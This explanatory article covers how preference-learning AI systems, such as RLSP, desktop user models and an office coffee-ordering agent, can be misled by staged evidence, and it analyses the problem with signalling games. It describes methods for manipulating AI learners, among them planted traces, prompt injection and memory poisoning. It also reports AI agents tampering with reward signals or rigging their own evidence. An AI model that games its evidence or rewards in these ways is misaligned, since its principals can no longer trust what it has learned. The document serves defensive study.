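# Staged Environments and AI Systems That Learn Preferences

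## What does it mean to stage an environment for an AI system?

Some AI systems infer what people want from the traces they leave, such as the contents of a room or the files open on a screen. Staging an environment means arranging those traces so that the system infers preferences that serve whoever arranged them.

Suppose an AI agent buys the coffee for an office. It stocks a dark roast and a light roast, and nobody has told it which one the staff prefer. Every Friday it counts the empty bags in a photo from a camera above the recycling bin and orders more of whichever roast seems to run out faster. People sometimes bring in a bag from home, so the agent cannot check the empties against its own orders. The company that sells the dark roast finds out how the agent decides. On Thursday evening its delivery driver drops a dozen empty dark-roast bags into the bin. On Friday the agent counts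 them, concludes that the office has switched to dark roast, and orders more of it.

The agent in this story is the *learner*, the system that infers preferences from what it observes. The staff are its *principals*, the people whose preferences it is supposed to serve. The supplier is the *stager*. Nobody lied to the agent in words, broke into its software or touched its camera.

The story is invented, but agents with this kind of job exist. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of the company's Claude model ran a small shop in the San Francisco office and decided what to stock. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and the agent was soon taking several orders for what it called specialty metal items. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) describes a Stockholm café where an agent built on Google's Gemini manages the inventory and sets up accounts with wholesalers. The San Francisco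 agent heard from its customers mostly through written messages, while the coffee agent in the story has only a bin to learn from.

Staging becomes possible when a learner treats the state of the world as evidence of preferences, and someone else can change that state and gains if the learner draws a false conclusion.

There is a good case for treating the state as evidence. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have already been acting on their preferences. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a room that Alice has been crossing, she has probably been taking care to avoid it, and the robot should too. A basket full of apples beside a tree suggests that she wants apples picked. The paper's algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), draws such conclusions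 from a single observed state. Desktop assistants now draw looser inferences from a stream of screenshots. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, 2025) presents a system that turns screenshots into plain-language statements about the user's habits, beliefs and preferences, each with a level of confidence. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique in Coco, an assistant that watches the desktop, writes down what the user is probably trying to do, and decides whether to offer help. Coco also learns from the user's response, counting a dismissed suggestion as evidence that the user did not want one.

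Whether others can change the state depends on the setting. Staff, cleaners, visitors and delivery drivers can all reach an office bin. Anyone who can email a computer's owner or add a file to a shared folder can put something on the screen, even though a screen looks more private than a bin. Locking the bin so that only staff could open it would keep the supplier out, but any member of staff could still stage its contents.

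Staging differs from accident because it requires that someone gain from a false inference. A cleaner who tips the neighbouring firm's rubbish into the same bin may mislead the agent as badly as the driver did, but the cleaner did not choose the bags for their effect and, unlike a stager, will not choose different ones if the agent changes its counting rule. The supplier profits when the agent concludes that the office likes dark roast, whether or not the conclusion is true. If the staff do love dark roast, the planted bags lead to the right order by luck, but they still carry no information, because the driver would have left them either way.

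### Who stages, and what they want

An outside seller would stage an environment to get orders. Microsoft (2026) found that legitimate businesses in a range of industries were already trying to make AI assistants favour their products. They used concealed text rather than staging, but their commercial motive was the same.

One of several users may stage an environment to get a larger share of what the learner provides. Suppose one light-roast enthusiast in the office brings in a week's empties from home. She is a principal, so the agent should give her taste some weight, but staging also gains her the weight that belongs to her colleagues. During the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the staff voted on a name for a new AI manager, and one employee told the shopkeeping agent that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". The agent accepted this without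 evidence. The employee made a false statement rather than arranging a scene, but the aim was also to pass off one person's wish as the wish of many.

Another AI agent may stage an environment to pursue whatever goal its owner gave it. The supplier's sales agent, told to raise orders from this office, could send the driver the instruction about the bags without any human at the company having thought of it. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes how such an incentive arises. Two people, each with an AI assistant, disagree about how much of two vaccines the assistants should make. Each assistant learns its own person's preference from what that person says. If one assistant can poison the other's human, that person gives no feedback, the other assistant never learns what to produce, and the poisoner's side gets more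 of what it wants. Unlike a stager, Ward's agent interferes with a person instead of a scene, but both gain by controlling what someone else's assistant learns.

People also arrange scenes for honest reasons. The office manager, tired of dark roast, might clear the counter and line up three empty light-roast bags under the camera to show the agent what to buy. Researchers have long given AI systems tasks this way, by choosing a goal state and presenting it. Shah and colleagues contrast that practice with their own setting, in which nobody chose the state for the robot's benefit. The manager's display is as deliberate as the supplier's and can look identical on camera, but it is not staging because she gains only if the agent gets her preference right. Much of the theory of AI assistance assumes that everyone is in her position. In the standard model, which Ward summarises, a human and an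 AI system play a cooperative game with a single shared reward that only the human can observe, so the human has no reason to mislead.

### What staging is not

The supplier could instead get its coffee ordered by printing small type on each bag that tells any AI system reading it to buy only dark roast. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes it to generative models taking in data and instructions through the same channel, which lets a third party who controls a document or web page insert commands there. The businesses that Microsoft caught had done this with buttons that offered an AI summary but also carried an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. A planted bag contains no command, so a perfect filter against hidden instructions would remove the small type but leave the bag, because the agent is meant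 to look at empty bags. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on agents' memories that falls between the two, in which an agent reads about another user's preference in a public post and stores it as its own user's.

Staging an environment also differs from tampering with sensors. If the driver taped a photograph of dark-roast bags over the camera lens, the agent would have a false picture of the bin. With planted bags, the picture is accurate, since the bin really does contain twelve dark-roast bags, but the agent draws the wrong conclusion about people from them. A tamper-proof camera would prevent the photograph trick but would still record the planted bags. AI safety research usually considers tampering by the AI system itself. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines measurement tampering as an AI system's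 interference with the sensors or data collection that measure its performance. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn by maximising a numerical reward. They distinguish altering the function that computes the reward from altering the information this function receives about the world. A coffee agent rewarded according to the bag count would be doing the latter if it turned the camera towards a fuller bin.

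The supplier might also change what the staff want. It could give away dark roast for a month until people came to like it, and the bags in the bin would then be accurate evidence of a real preference. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such cases with a reward function that changes over time, partly in response to what an AI system does. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He would rate this at −100 at first, but once it has made him a believer, he rates each later showing at +100. Over more than two steps, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. Bob would disagree with his earlier self about whether this served him, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle the question. Staging doesn't raise this question,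 because the staff want what they wanted before and the agent is wrong about it. But staging can lead to a change in preferences. If the planted bags keep dark roast on the shelf for a year, some of the staff may come to like it.

Finally, a learner can rig its own evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can secure the higher reward by asking the mother. The paper calls a learning process *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change, on average, the reward function it ends up with. It calls the process *uninfluenceable* if that reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that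 the agent's questions reveal the answer without affecting it. The child's process is uninfluenceable when the parents are certain to agree.

An agent can still manipulate a learning process that has only the weaker property, unriggability. In a chess example, a coin toss assigns the agent a colour and a reward for winning with it, but before the toss the agent may swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of ending up with either reward function stays at one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent still swaps because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

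Suppose the coffee agent earns its reward by satisfying whatever preference it has learned, and that dark roast takes one click to reorder while light roast takes several phone calls. The agent would then benefit from photographing only the bin on the floor where the dark-roast drinkers sit. In staging, someone else selects what the agent sees. An uninfluenceable learner may still be misled, because the definition of "uninfluenceable" restricts the agent's own actions but not the delivery driver's.

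An AI system can also create the evidence it learns from without any motive for doing so. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) includes a case in which an assistant makes a suggestion about buying audiobooks, the user changes the subject, and the memory system records the suggestion as the user's own choice. Agents that later consult this memory follow the supposed preference without checking it. A coffee agent would make the same mistake if it happened to stock only dark roast for a month and then took a bin full of dark-roast bags as evidence that the staff preferred dark roast.

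### Updating beliefs, and playing against a sender

To say how far a piece of evidence should move the learner, one needs the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose that in an office that prefers dark roast, dark bags outnumber light ones in 80% of weeks, and that in an office that prefers light roast this happens in only 20% of weeks, after a party, say. A bin with mostly dark bags then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, in favour of dark roast. Bayes' rule gives the update:

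odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

An agent that began at odds of 1 to 1 moves to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If it had begun at odds of 1 to 3 for dark roast, the same bin would move it to 4 to 3, or about 57%.

These figures assume that the bags got there in the ordinary way. When somebody may have chosen them for their effect, the right tool is a *signalling game*, a model with two players, a *sender* and a *receiver*. The sender knows something that the receiver does not, which economists call the sender's *type*, and does something observable, the *signal*. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, draws a conclusion and acts. Each player's payoff can depend on the type, the signal and the action. Here the supplier is the sender, and its type is what it knows from its own tastings about which roast the office prefers. Its signal is to plant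 bags or leave the bin alone, and the agent responds with an order. The supplier wants the agent to order dark roast whatever the staff prefer, while the agent wants to order the roast they like.

In a *separating* outcome, different types send different signals. The office manager produces one if she sets out a dark-roast bag when the office prefers dark and a light-roast bag when it prefers light, so the agent can tell the preference from the bag. In a *pooling* outcome, every type sends the same signal. If the supplier fills the bin with dark-roast bags every week regardless of what people drink, a dark-heavy bin is certain under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the agent should keep the odds it started with.

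There are also intermediate cases. Suppose an untouched bin always shows the true preference, and the supplier plants dark-roast bags only every other week when the office prefers light roast. A dark-heavy bin is then certain if the office prefers dark roast and has a 50% chance if it prefers light, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Economists call such outcomes *semi-separating*.

Game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone and the receiver's beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the receiver's beliefs after a signal that no type ever sends, so the model has to specify those separately. A supplier that plants bags every week and an agent that trusts the bin are not in equilibrium if most offices prefer light roast, because the agent would do better to order light roast without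 checking the bin. A *naive learner* assumes that nobody arranged the evidence with it in mind, so it keeps multiplying its odds by 4 every Friday when the correct multiplier is 1.

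## How does an AI system infer preferences from the state of the world?

The coffee agent reasons backwards from the bin to the people who filled it. Shah and colleagues formalized this reasoning for a household robot. In their example, Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase. A robot that pursues only the stated goal takes the shortest path, straight through the vase. People tend to forget to mention such preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them, which is also why the surroundings are evidence of them.

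### Rewards, behaviour and mistakes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a *reward*, a number that scores each situation, and the system learns to collect as much reward as possible. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the system instead watches someone act and looks for the reward that would best explain their actions. For example, a person who repeatedly takes a longer route around a vase behaves as if broken vases had a negative reward.

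People also make mistakes and act on whims, so IRL needs a model of imperfect choice. The usual one describes a *noisily rational* person, also called Boltzmann-rational, who picks better options more often but not always:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With β = 1, someone choosing between two options whose values differ by 3 takes the better one about 95% of the time. If the values differ by only 0.1, that falls to about 52%. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the formula. The formula describes the most random behaviour possible for a person whose choices fall short of the best reward by a given amount on average, so it assumes nothing more about what kind of mistakes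 the person makes.

IRL normally needs demonstrations, which are step-by-step records of what a person did. A robot that has just arrived in Alice's house has none and sees only the state of the room after her actions.

### How RLSP works

RLSP fills in the missing demonstrations by considering everything Alice might have done. It starts with a list of *features*, things about a state that might matter to her, such as the number of broken vases or whether she is standing on a carpet. The designers write this list by hand. The reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features:

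reward = θ₁ × (broken vases) + θ₂ × (standing on carpet) + …

Learning what Alice wants then means finding the weights, written together as θ. A strongly negative θ₁ means that she wants vases intact.

For any candidate θ, RLSP works out how a noisily rational Alice would behave over a fixed number of time steps, T. The value of an action in this calculation includes the reward she can expect to collect afterwards, so she may accept a detour now to avoid a loss later. The algorithm can then compute the probability of any particular past. It multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probability of each action she took and the probability that the world responded as it did. Finally it adds up every past that ends in the state the robot sees:

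P(observed state | θ) = sum of P(past | θ) over all pasts that end in that state

RLSP looks for the θ that maximizes this probability. It starts with a guess and improves it in small steps. For each possible past, IRL gives the direction in which θ should move if Alice had acted that way. RLSP averages these directions, giving more weight to pasts that are more probable given the observed state and the current guess.

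The more often Alice has crossed the room, the more strongly an intact vase suggests that she cares about vases. Suppose she crosses once a day, and the way through the vase is as quick as the way around it. If she does not care about vases, she goes around half the time. If breaking one would reduce her reward by 3 units, she goes around about 95% of the time. After one crossing, an intact vase is only 1.9 times as likely if she cares as if she does not. After five crossings, the vase survives with a probability of about 78% if she cares and 3% if she does not, a likelihood ratio of about 25. Her opinion of carpets does not affect whether the vase survives, so its survival is no evidence of what she thinks of them.

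The robot still has its own task. The inferred reward is usually highest for the state in which the robot found the room, so a robot that followed only that reward would often stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore added the inferred reward to the stated one, with a tuning parameter to balance them. They regard the sum as a stopgap, because Alice's inferred reward mostly favours keeping things as they are, while the task usually requires changing something. One alternative they suggest is that the robot tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do.

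### Tests in small grid worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small grid worlds against three simpler robots. One followed only the stated reward. Another was also penalised for any change to the room's features. The last used a method called relative reachability, which penalises actions that make other states harder to reach, as breaking a vase does. At first the experimenters gave RLSP Alice's starting point.

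| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple picking, with no stated task | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, train included in the stated reward | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
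| Batteries, train left out of the stated reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the vase room, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, as hoped. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, but only because the room's layout left Alice few possible routes, and most of them crossed carpet.

The toy train ran along a fixed track and broke if the robot stepped on it. RLSP gave a negative weight to broken trains and no weight to the train's position, since the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted. The robot penalized for every change broke the train immediately to keep it in the same place.

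In the orchard, the stated reward was zero everywhere, so the robot had no instructions. The basket had been empty when Alice began and now held two apples. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket and did not want them left on the trees, so its robot picked more. The battery test also required the robot to continue something Alice had started. Only one of two batteries remained and the train was still running, so RLSP inferred that she wanted it to run, and its robot delivered the remaining battery. RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries. The scene gave little basis for telling whether she wanted to keep the train running or get rid of batteries, since either wish would have led her to put one in the train.

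RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. She would have left it intact whether she cared about it or not, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase on its way to a different goal. The failure disappeared when the experimenters withheld Alice's starting point and had RLSP treat every starting state as equally likely, because some of the possible pasts then took her near the vase. The same change removed the falsely inferred liking for carpets. It also weakened some correct inferences, since the basket might have held an apple or two from the start.

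RLSP's results also depended on T, the assumed length of the past. When T was shorter than the time Alice had been acting, RLSP's estimate of what she wanted became less certain, because one or two actions can serve many goals. When T was too long, RLSP still learned what to avoid, since a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence of care. But it got worse at learning what to do, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps cannot want apples very much. In the battery world, a past of 100 steps left only one explanation, that Alice had waited until step 98 to insert the battery, and hardly any reward would explain that delay. A dozen empty coffee bags could be misread in the same way, since they suggest enthusiasm if the cleaner emptied the bin yesterday and indifference if nobody has emptied it for months.

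### Simulating the past with learned models

A computer can account for every possible past in a small grid world, but not for a body with many joints that move continuously. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum over all possible pasts with a sample of plausible ones. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, simulates backwards in time using two neural networks. The first predicts which action led to a given state, and the second uses that action and the resulting state to predict the previous state. Repeating these two steps produces a possible history. Both networks train on ordinary forward simulations, where the earlier states and actions are known.

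To improve its guess about the reward, Deep RLSP simulates backwards from the observed state and adds up the features along the way. It then simulates forwards from the earliest point it reached, with an imaginary person acting on the current guess, and adds up those features too. It uses the difference between the two totals to adjust the weight its guess gives each feature. Suppose the current guess is that the user likes breaking vases. The backward run from an intact vase contains no broken vase, but the forward run does, so the weight on broken vases falls. The weights stop changing when the two totals match.

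Deep RLSP also learns its own features, using a network that compresses states into a few numbers. The reward is still a weighted sum of these features, because an unrestricted reward network trained on a single state might reward that exact state and nothing else.

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on bodies in a physics simulator. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 snapshots of it in action, and gave Deep RLSP the snapshots without the reward. On a running task with a two-legged "cheetah", the expert scored 13,236, while Deep RLSP scored 4,591 from one snapshot and 6,917 from ten. Deep RLSP also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from a single snapshot, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. It needed 50 snapshots to learn a jump that resembled the expert's. The snapshots recorded each joint's speed as well as its position, so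 they held more information than a photograph of a bin.

A cruder method, which ignored the past and rewarded states that resembled the average snapshot, did surprisingly well when the cheetah had to run backwards. It scored 12,829 from ten snapshots, against 7,917 for Deep RLSP. Apparently one running posture is enough to specify running. The cruder method failed at balancing a pole, scoring 3 out of a possible 1,000 from ten snapshots, against 335 for Deep RLSP. It also learned nothing resembling the cheetah's balancing behavior.

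An AI system could not infer some preferences even from a perfect reconstruction of the past. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The room is only as tidy as he has had time to make it, and he may want it much tidier.

### Treating a state as a choice

Jeon and colleagues describe this kind of inference and many other ways of learning what people want in a single framework. Their *reward-rational choice* formalism treats anything a person does as choosing one option from a set. To interpret the choice, a robot needs the set of options the person had and the behaviour each option stands for. It then applies the noisily rational formula and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

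The options a person chose from are sometimes easy to identify. If a person watches two robot movements and picks one, those two movements are the options. If a person switches the robot off, the alternative was to leave it running, so the robot learns that standing still was better than what it was about to do. When a robot finds shoes lined up by a door, the options are all the ways the hallway could have looked, and someone has in effect chosen this one.

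The formalism scores a state by averaging the reward over all the human histories that could have ended in it, then comparing that average with the averages for other states the person could have produced. RLSP instead computes the probability of each history and then adds the probabilities. The two calculations generally give different numbers, but both favour rewards under which the observed state was a good one to bring about.

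In this framework, the robot isn't told what the alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can lead to a worse inference. In the coffee office, the agent assumes the staff chose a bin of mostly dark-roast bags over one of mostly light-roast bags. If the delivery driver filled the bin, the staff never made that choice. The driver chose to plant the bags rather than drive on, which is good evidence of what the supplier wants.

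Combining evidence can make such an error larger. The formalism multiplies the probabilities of separate signals, on the assumption that they are independent once the reward is known. If a driver leaves empty bags in the bin and a half-used bag on the counter as part of one plan, an agent that multiplies the probabilities of these two signals counts the plan twice.

### Systems that read preferences now

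RLSP and Deep RLSP worked in simulations and needed a model of how the simulated world behaves. The desktop assistants of 2025 and 2026 instead use large language models to infer preferences, without summing over possible pasts. Household robotics still uses arrangements of objects directly. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes methods that infer how people organise their belongings from past layouts and the current scene.

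The general user model that Shaikh introduced in 2025 takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A model that can read images then transcribes the content and describes what the user did. An audit step tries to block anything the user would not expect the system to keep, such as a bank password. Next, a language model writes a proposition stating what the observation suggests about the user and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The system searches for related propositions, favoring recent ones, and uses the new proposition to revise them. In one example, a user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and later sends some to a colleague during a meeting. Each observation yields a proposition with confidence 6. The revised proposition, that such recipes regularly distract the user, gets a 10.

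Shaikh tested the system on 18 people, each of whom supplied 200 emails and judged a sample of the results. They rated about 76% of the propositions as accurate, including all of those in which the system had the highest confidence. Simpler versions of the system, without the retrieval step or without both retrieval and revision, were about as accurate, at 73% and 74%, but the full system's confidence matched its accuracy better. When the two differed, its confidence was usually too low. In a second test, with five people and several days of screenshots, accuracy was 79%.

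One participant in the email test found propositions based on a phishing message. The system had mistaken the scammer's bait for the participant's interest, with fairly high confidence. Nobody had designed the message to fool a user model, but Shaikh points out that an attacker could, and suggests that the system might ask the user to confirm anything that seems out of character, or filter suspicious content before learning from it.

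Coco, the desktop assistant of Shao and colleagues, builds its long-term memory from propositions of this kind. They note that the user never confirms the propositions in Shaikh's system, and they add the user's reaction to each offer of help as a check. In a week-long study with ten people, Coco's F1 score for offering help at the right moments rose from 0.199 to 0.515. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the assistant interrupts needlessly or misses moments when the user wants help. Here it measures only timing, so it doesn't show whether Coco's beliefs about its users were true. One of the researchers also examined what Coco had learned from a week on their own computer. By the second day, it was treating a visible "TODO" as a sign that help would be welcome. By the fifth, it distinguished between a user who was filling in the item and one who was only scrolling past. The later rule would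 be harder for someone else to exploit, because a colleague can type "TODO" into a shared document but cannot make the user start work on it.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer why people do things as well as what they do. It starts with plain observations from screenshots. A language model groups observations from the same day that form a pattern or conflict with each other, and proposes a motive for each group. It then groups these daily insights in the same way to find motives that recur across days. The same observation can support several insights. For example, volunteering for extra work might suggest overcommitment when grouped with a crowded schedule, and procrastination when grouped with unfinished tasks.

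Nine people compared the results with those of a general user model, giving 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to +3. The insights scored much higher on average for depth (1.17 against −0.37), meaning that they revealed something important about the person. They scored somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), but that gap could be due to chance. In a second study, with 12 people, an agent called Dawn used such insights to propose actions. Participants found its proposals better at meeting their underlying needs than those of an agent that knew only the task's context (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale). They found the two agents' proposals equally useful in the moment.

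The system's errors were often misinterpretations. The system saw one student only during spring break and drew conclusions that did not fit the rest of her life. It told another participant that the time he spent cooking with friends was harming his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but rejected the judgement. Misreadings like these matter for staging because each layer of the lattice works only from the layer beneath it. A planted document recorded as a neutral observation could lead, two layers later, to a claim about someone's motives. But the system links each insight to its supporting observations, so a person could trace the claim back.

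Files provide another kind of trace. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FileGram*, had an AI agent play 20 invented users with different working habits, each carrying out 32 tasks, and tested how well memory systems could identify those habits from the record. Their own system answered 59.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 51.9% for the best rival and 25.4% for a model with no record of the user. When the researchers replaced the clean logs with screen recordings of real people, every system fell below 10%. They also found that a record of what users did to their files revealed more than the contents of a shared workspace, and they regard a user's own edits as a much stronger signature than downloaded files or templates. The more revealing evidence is also harder for an outsider to plant. A supplier can get a brochure into someone's downloads folder more easily than it can fake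 a record of that person rewriting a document over an afternoon.

### Assumptions that a stager can break

These methods differ greatly in their machinery, but a stager can defeat them through a few shared assumptions.

RLSP and Deep RLSP assume that one person created the scene. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that in any realistic setting many people act at once and jointly produce the state, and they expect such settings to need new algorithms. An office bin breaks the assumption even without staging, since dozens of people with different tastes fill it. The calculation then treats the driver's contribution as if it came from one more coffee drinker. The same error occurred when the general user model treated the phishing email, which someone else wrote, as evidence about the owner of the inbox.

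FileGram suggests that a system may be able to notice an intruder. In one test, Liu and colleagues hid one user's session among those of a similar user and asked systems to find it. The two best systems picked it out in about 70% of cases, while several others did little better than guessing. But the intruder in this test was working in its own way, whereas a stager has a reason to imitate the user's habits.

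Another assumption is that the person who made the scene was pursuing their own ends within it. The imaginary Alice of RLSP picks apples because she wants apples, and the model gives her no reason to care what a robot will later conclude from the basket. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) makes the same assumption when it infers people's preferences from their web browsing. It assumes that their beliefs explain their actions, given what they saw when they acted. The assumption fails for the light-roast enthusiast who carries empties in from home, and for anyone else who acts out a false preference because a system is watching. Her behaviour is rational, but she is trying to influence the agent's next order, which the model leaves out.

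RLSP also assumes that the learner knows what could have happened without human action. Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm the exact rules of each grid world, and they explain that without such rules it is hard to tell whether people created a given feature of the scene. The algorithm knew that the toy train moved on its own, so it drew no conclusion from the train's position. Similarly, a coffee agent could ignore the twelve dark-roast bags in the bin if it knew that a driver drops them there every Thursday. An agent that has never heard of the driver has to attribute the bags to the only cause it knows, which is people drinking coffee. Even an agent that knows about the driver could be misled, because the supplier, unlike the train on its track, can change the day or the number of bags once the agent has learned the pattern.

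### The naive calculation

The coffee agent makes the same kind of inference as RLSP, but with two possible rewards instead of a range of weights. Using the earlier likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, it raises its probability that the staff prefer dark roast from 0.5 to 0.8 when it sees a dark-heavy bin. As in RLSP, the 0.2 is a sum over possible pasts. In an office that prefers light roast, a party might produce a dark-heavy bin in 15% of weeks, and a shortage of light roast might produce one in another 5%.

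If the agent sees a second dark-heavy bin and treats it as independent evidence, the probability rises to about 0.94, and after a third to about 0.98.

The arithmetic is correct, but the agent would reach the same 0.8 if the supplier had planted every bag, because its list of possible pasts doesn't include one in which the driver fills the bin. Omitting that past amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

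## Can evidence that costs nothing to arrange still inform the system?

Once the coffee agent recognizes that somebody may have filled the bin on purpose, it could overcorrect by ignoring everything that people can change for free. It would then disregard much of the evidence in an office, including shelf labels, the order of the jars, notes on the fridge, and preferences typed into a chat window. Economists call a message *cheap talk* when it costs the sender the same, usually nothing, whether it is true or false.

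Cheap talk can always fail to convey information. If the agent ignores notes, nobody has a reason to write accurate ones, and if the notes are inaccurate, the agent is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT that every cheap-talk game has one. But some of these games also have equilibria in which the messages carry information, because the sender and the receiver want partly the same thing.

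### A colleague who wants a little more dark roast

Suppose the agent must decide what share of the next order should be dark roast. The share that would suit the staff best, θ, lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and the agent considers every value equally likely. A colleague has asked around and knows θ. She can leave a note, but she would like the order to contain slightly more dark roast than the staff as a whole want. Both dislike large misses much more than small ones:

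agent's loss = (order − θ)²

colleague's loss = (order − (θ + b))², with b = 0.1

The number b is her *bias*. If the agent took her note literally, she would write 0.4 when the truth was 0.3, and if it subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would write 0.5. She can undo any such correction by exaggerating more, so she cannot pass on the exact figure in any equilibrium.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. With a bias of 0.1, the colleague can use at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The agent then orders the middle of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65.

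The cutoff is the value of θ at which the colleague is indifferent between the two messages. When θ is 0.3, she wants an order of 0.4, which is halfway between the low response of 0.15 and the high response of 0.65. When θ is 0.2, she wants 0.3, which is closer to the low response, so she truthfully reports "low". When θ is above 0.3, she prefers the high response. A cutoff at 0.5 would not work, because the responses would be 0.25 and 0.75. If θ were 0.45, she would want 0.55 and would report "high" even though θ was below the cutoff.

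A report of "low", which goes against her bias, narrows the truth to a range 0.3 wide, while a report of "high" narrows it only to a range 0.7 wide.

For any bias, the cutoff c must put her preferred order, c + b, halfway between the two responses, c/2 and (1 + c)/2. Solving for c gives:

c = 1/2 − 2b

The low interval shrinks as the bias grows and disappears at b = 0.25. From that point up, she would report "high" whatever she knew, so her note conveys nothing. Smaller biases allow more messages. Each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it, so three intervals fit only if b is less than 1/12. With a bias of 0.05, the cutoffs between them are about 0.13 and 0.47.

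An agent that ignored the note and ordered half dark roast would typically miss the right share by 29 percentage points (root-mean-square error). An agent that uses the two-message note misses by 18. The vagueness also hurts the colleague, who would do better on average if she could commit to reporting θ exactly. But once she knows θ, she is tempted to report a slightly different value.

More conversation helps only slightly. Wolitzky describes a scheme for the same bias in which the sender first reports whether θ is above 0.2. If it is, a public lottery gives her a 5/9 chance to also report whether it is above 0.4. The risk of being left with a vague message makes her more willing to admit a low value, but the agent's typical error falls by less than half a point.

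Designers can help much more by fixing the agent's response in advance. In the cheap-talk model, the receiver always makes the best use of what it has just learned, but a program can follow a rule. Suppose the agent must order whatever share the colleague names, up to 90%. She will then name θ + 0.1, and the agent will never miss by more than 10 points. Its typical error is 9 points, half of what it was with the two-message note. Wolitzky gives a cap of 1 − b as the best rule of this kind for biases below one half. Taking her at her word works here because the designers know that her bias is small, whereas a dark-roast supplier would name 90% every week.

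### Whose bias?

The supplier in the running example has no fixed b. It sells only dark roast and wants the largest possible order, whatever the staff like. If one message led to a bigger order than another, the supplier would always send it, so none of its free messages can influence an agent that understands this. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) summarise the general result that talk about a single dimension can inform only if the incentive to exaggerate is not too large.

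A supplier that sells both roasts can be more useful. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. The buyer's value for each good is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, as is the value of buying nothing. If the seller stays silent, each good is worth 1/2 on average, and the buyer buys half the time. If the seller truthfully reports which good is better, that good is worth 2/3 on average, and the buyer buys two-thirds of the time. The seller wants a sale but does not care which good it sells, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust. A seller with a small private reason to push dark roast, such as surplus stock, would say dark roast was better whether or not it was.

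A co-worker's bias is the gap between the order she wants and the order that would be best for everyone. It can be small, as in the worked case, or large enough to make her note useless. The light-roast enthusiast who brings in empties from home is biased in the other direction.

A user whose assistant works only for her has no bias when she tells it what she likes. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, provided she and the assistant understand her words the same way. She becomes biased when the assistant also has to respect a budget or someone else's wishes. The same person may therefore report reliably on her own cup but not on the office order.

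These calculations assume the receiver knows the bias. An agent that finds an unsigned note on the fridge doesn't know the writer's bias, so it has to consider who might have written it.

### Evidence that people can hide but not forge

Some evidence is hard to fake but easy to withhold. Suppose the supplier held a blind tasting and has a signed sheet with the staff's score for dark roast, from 1 to 5. The supplier can show the agent the sheet or say nothing, but it cannot change the score. The agent orders more when it expects a higher score.

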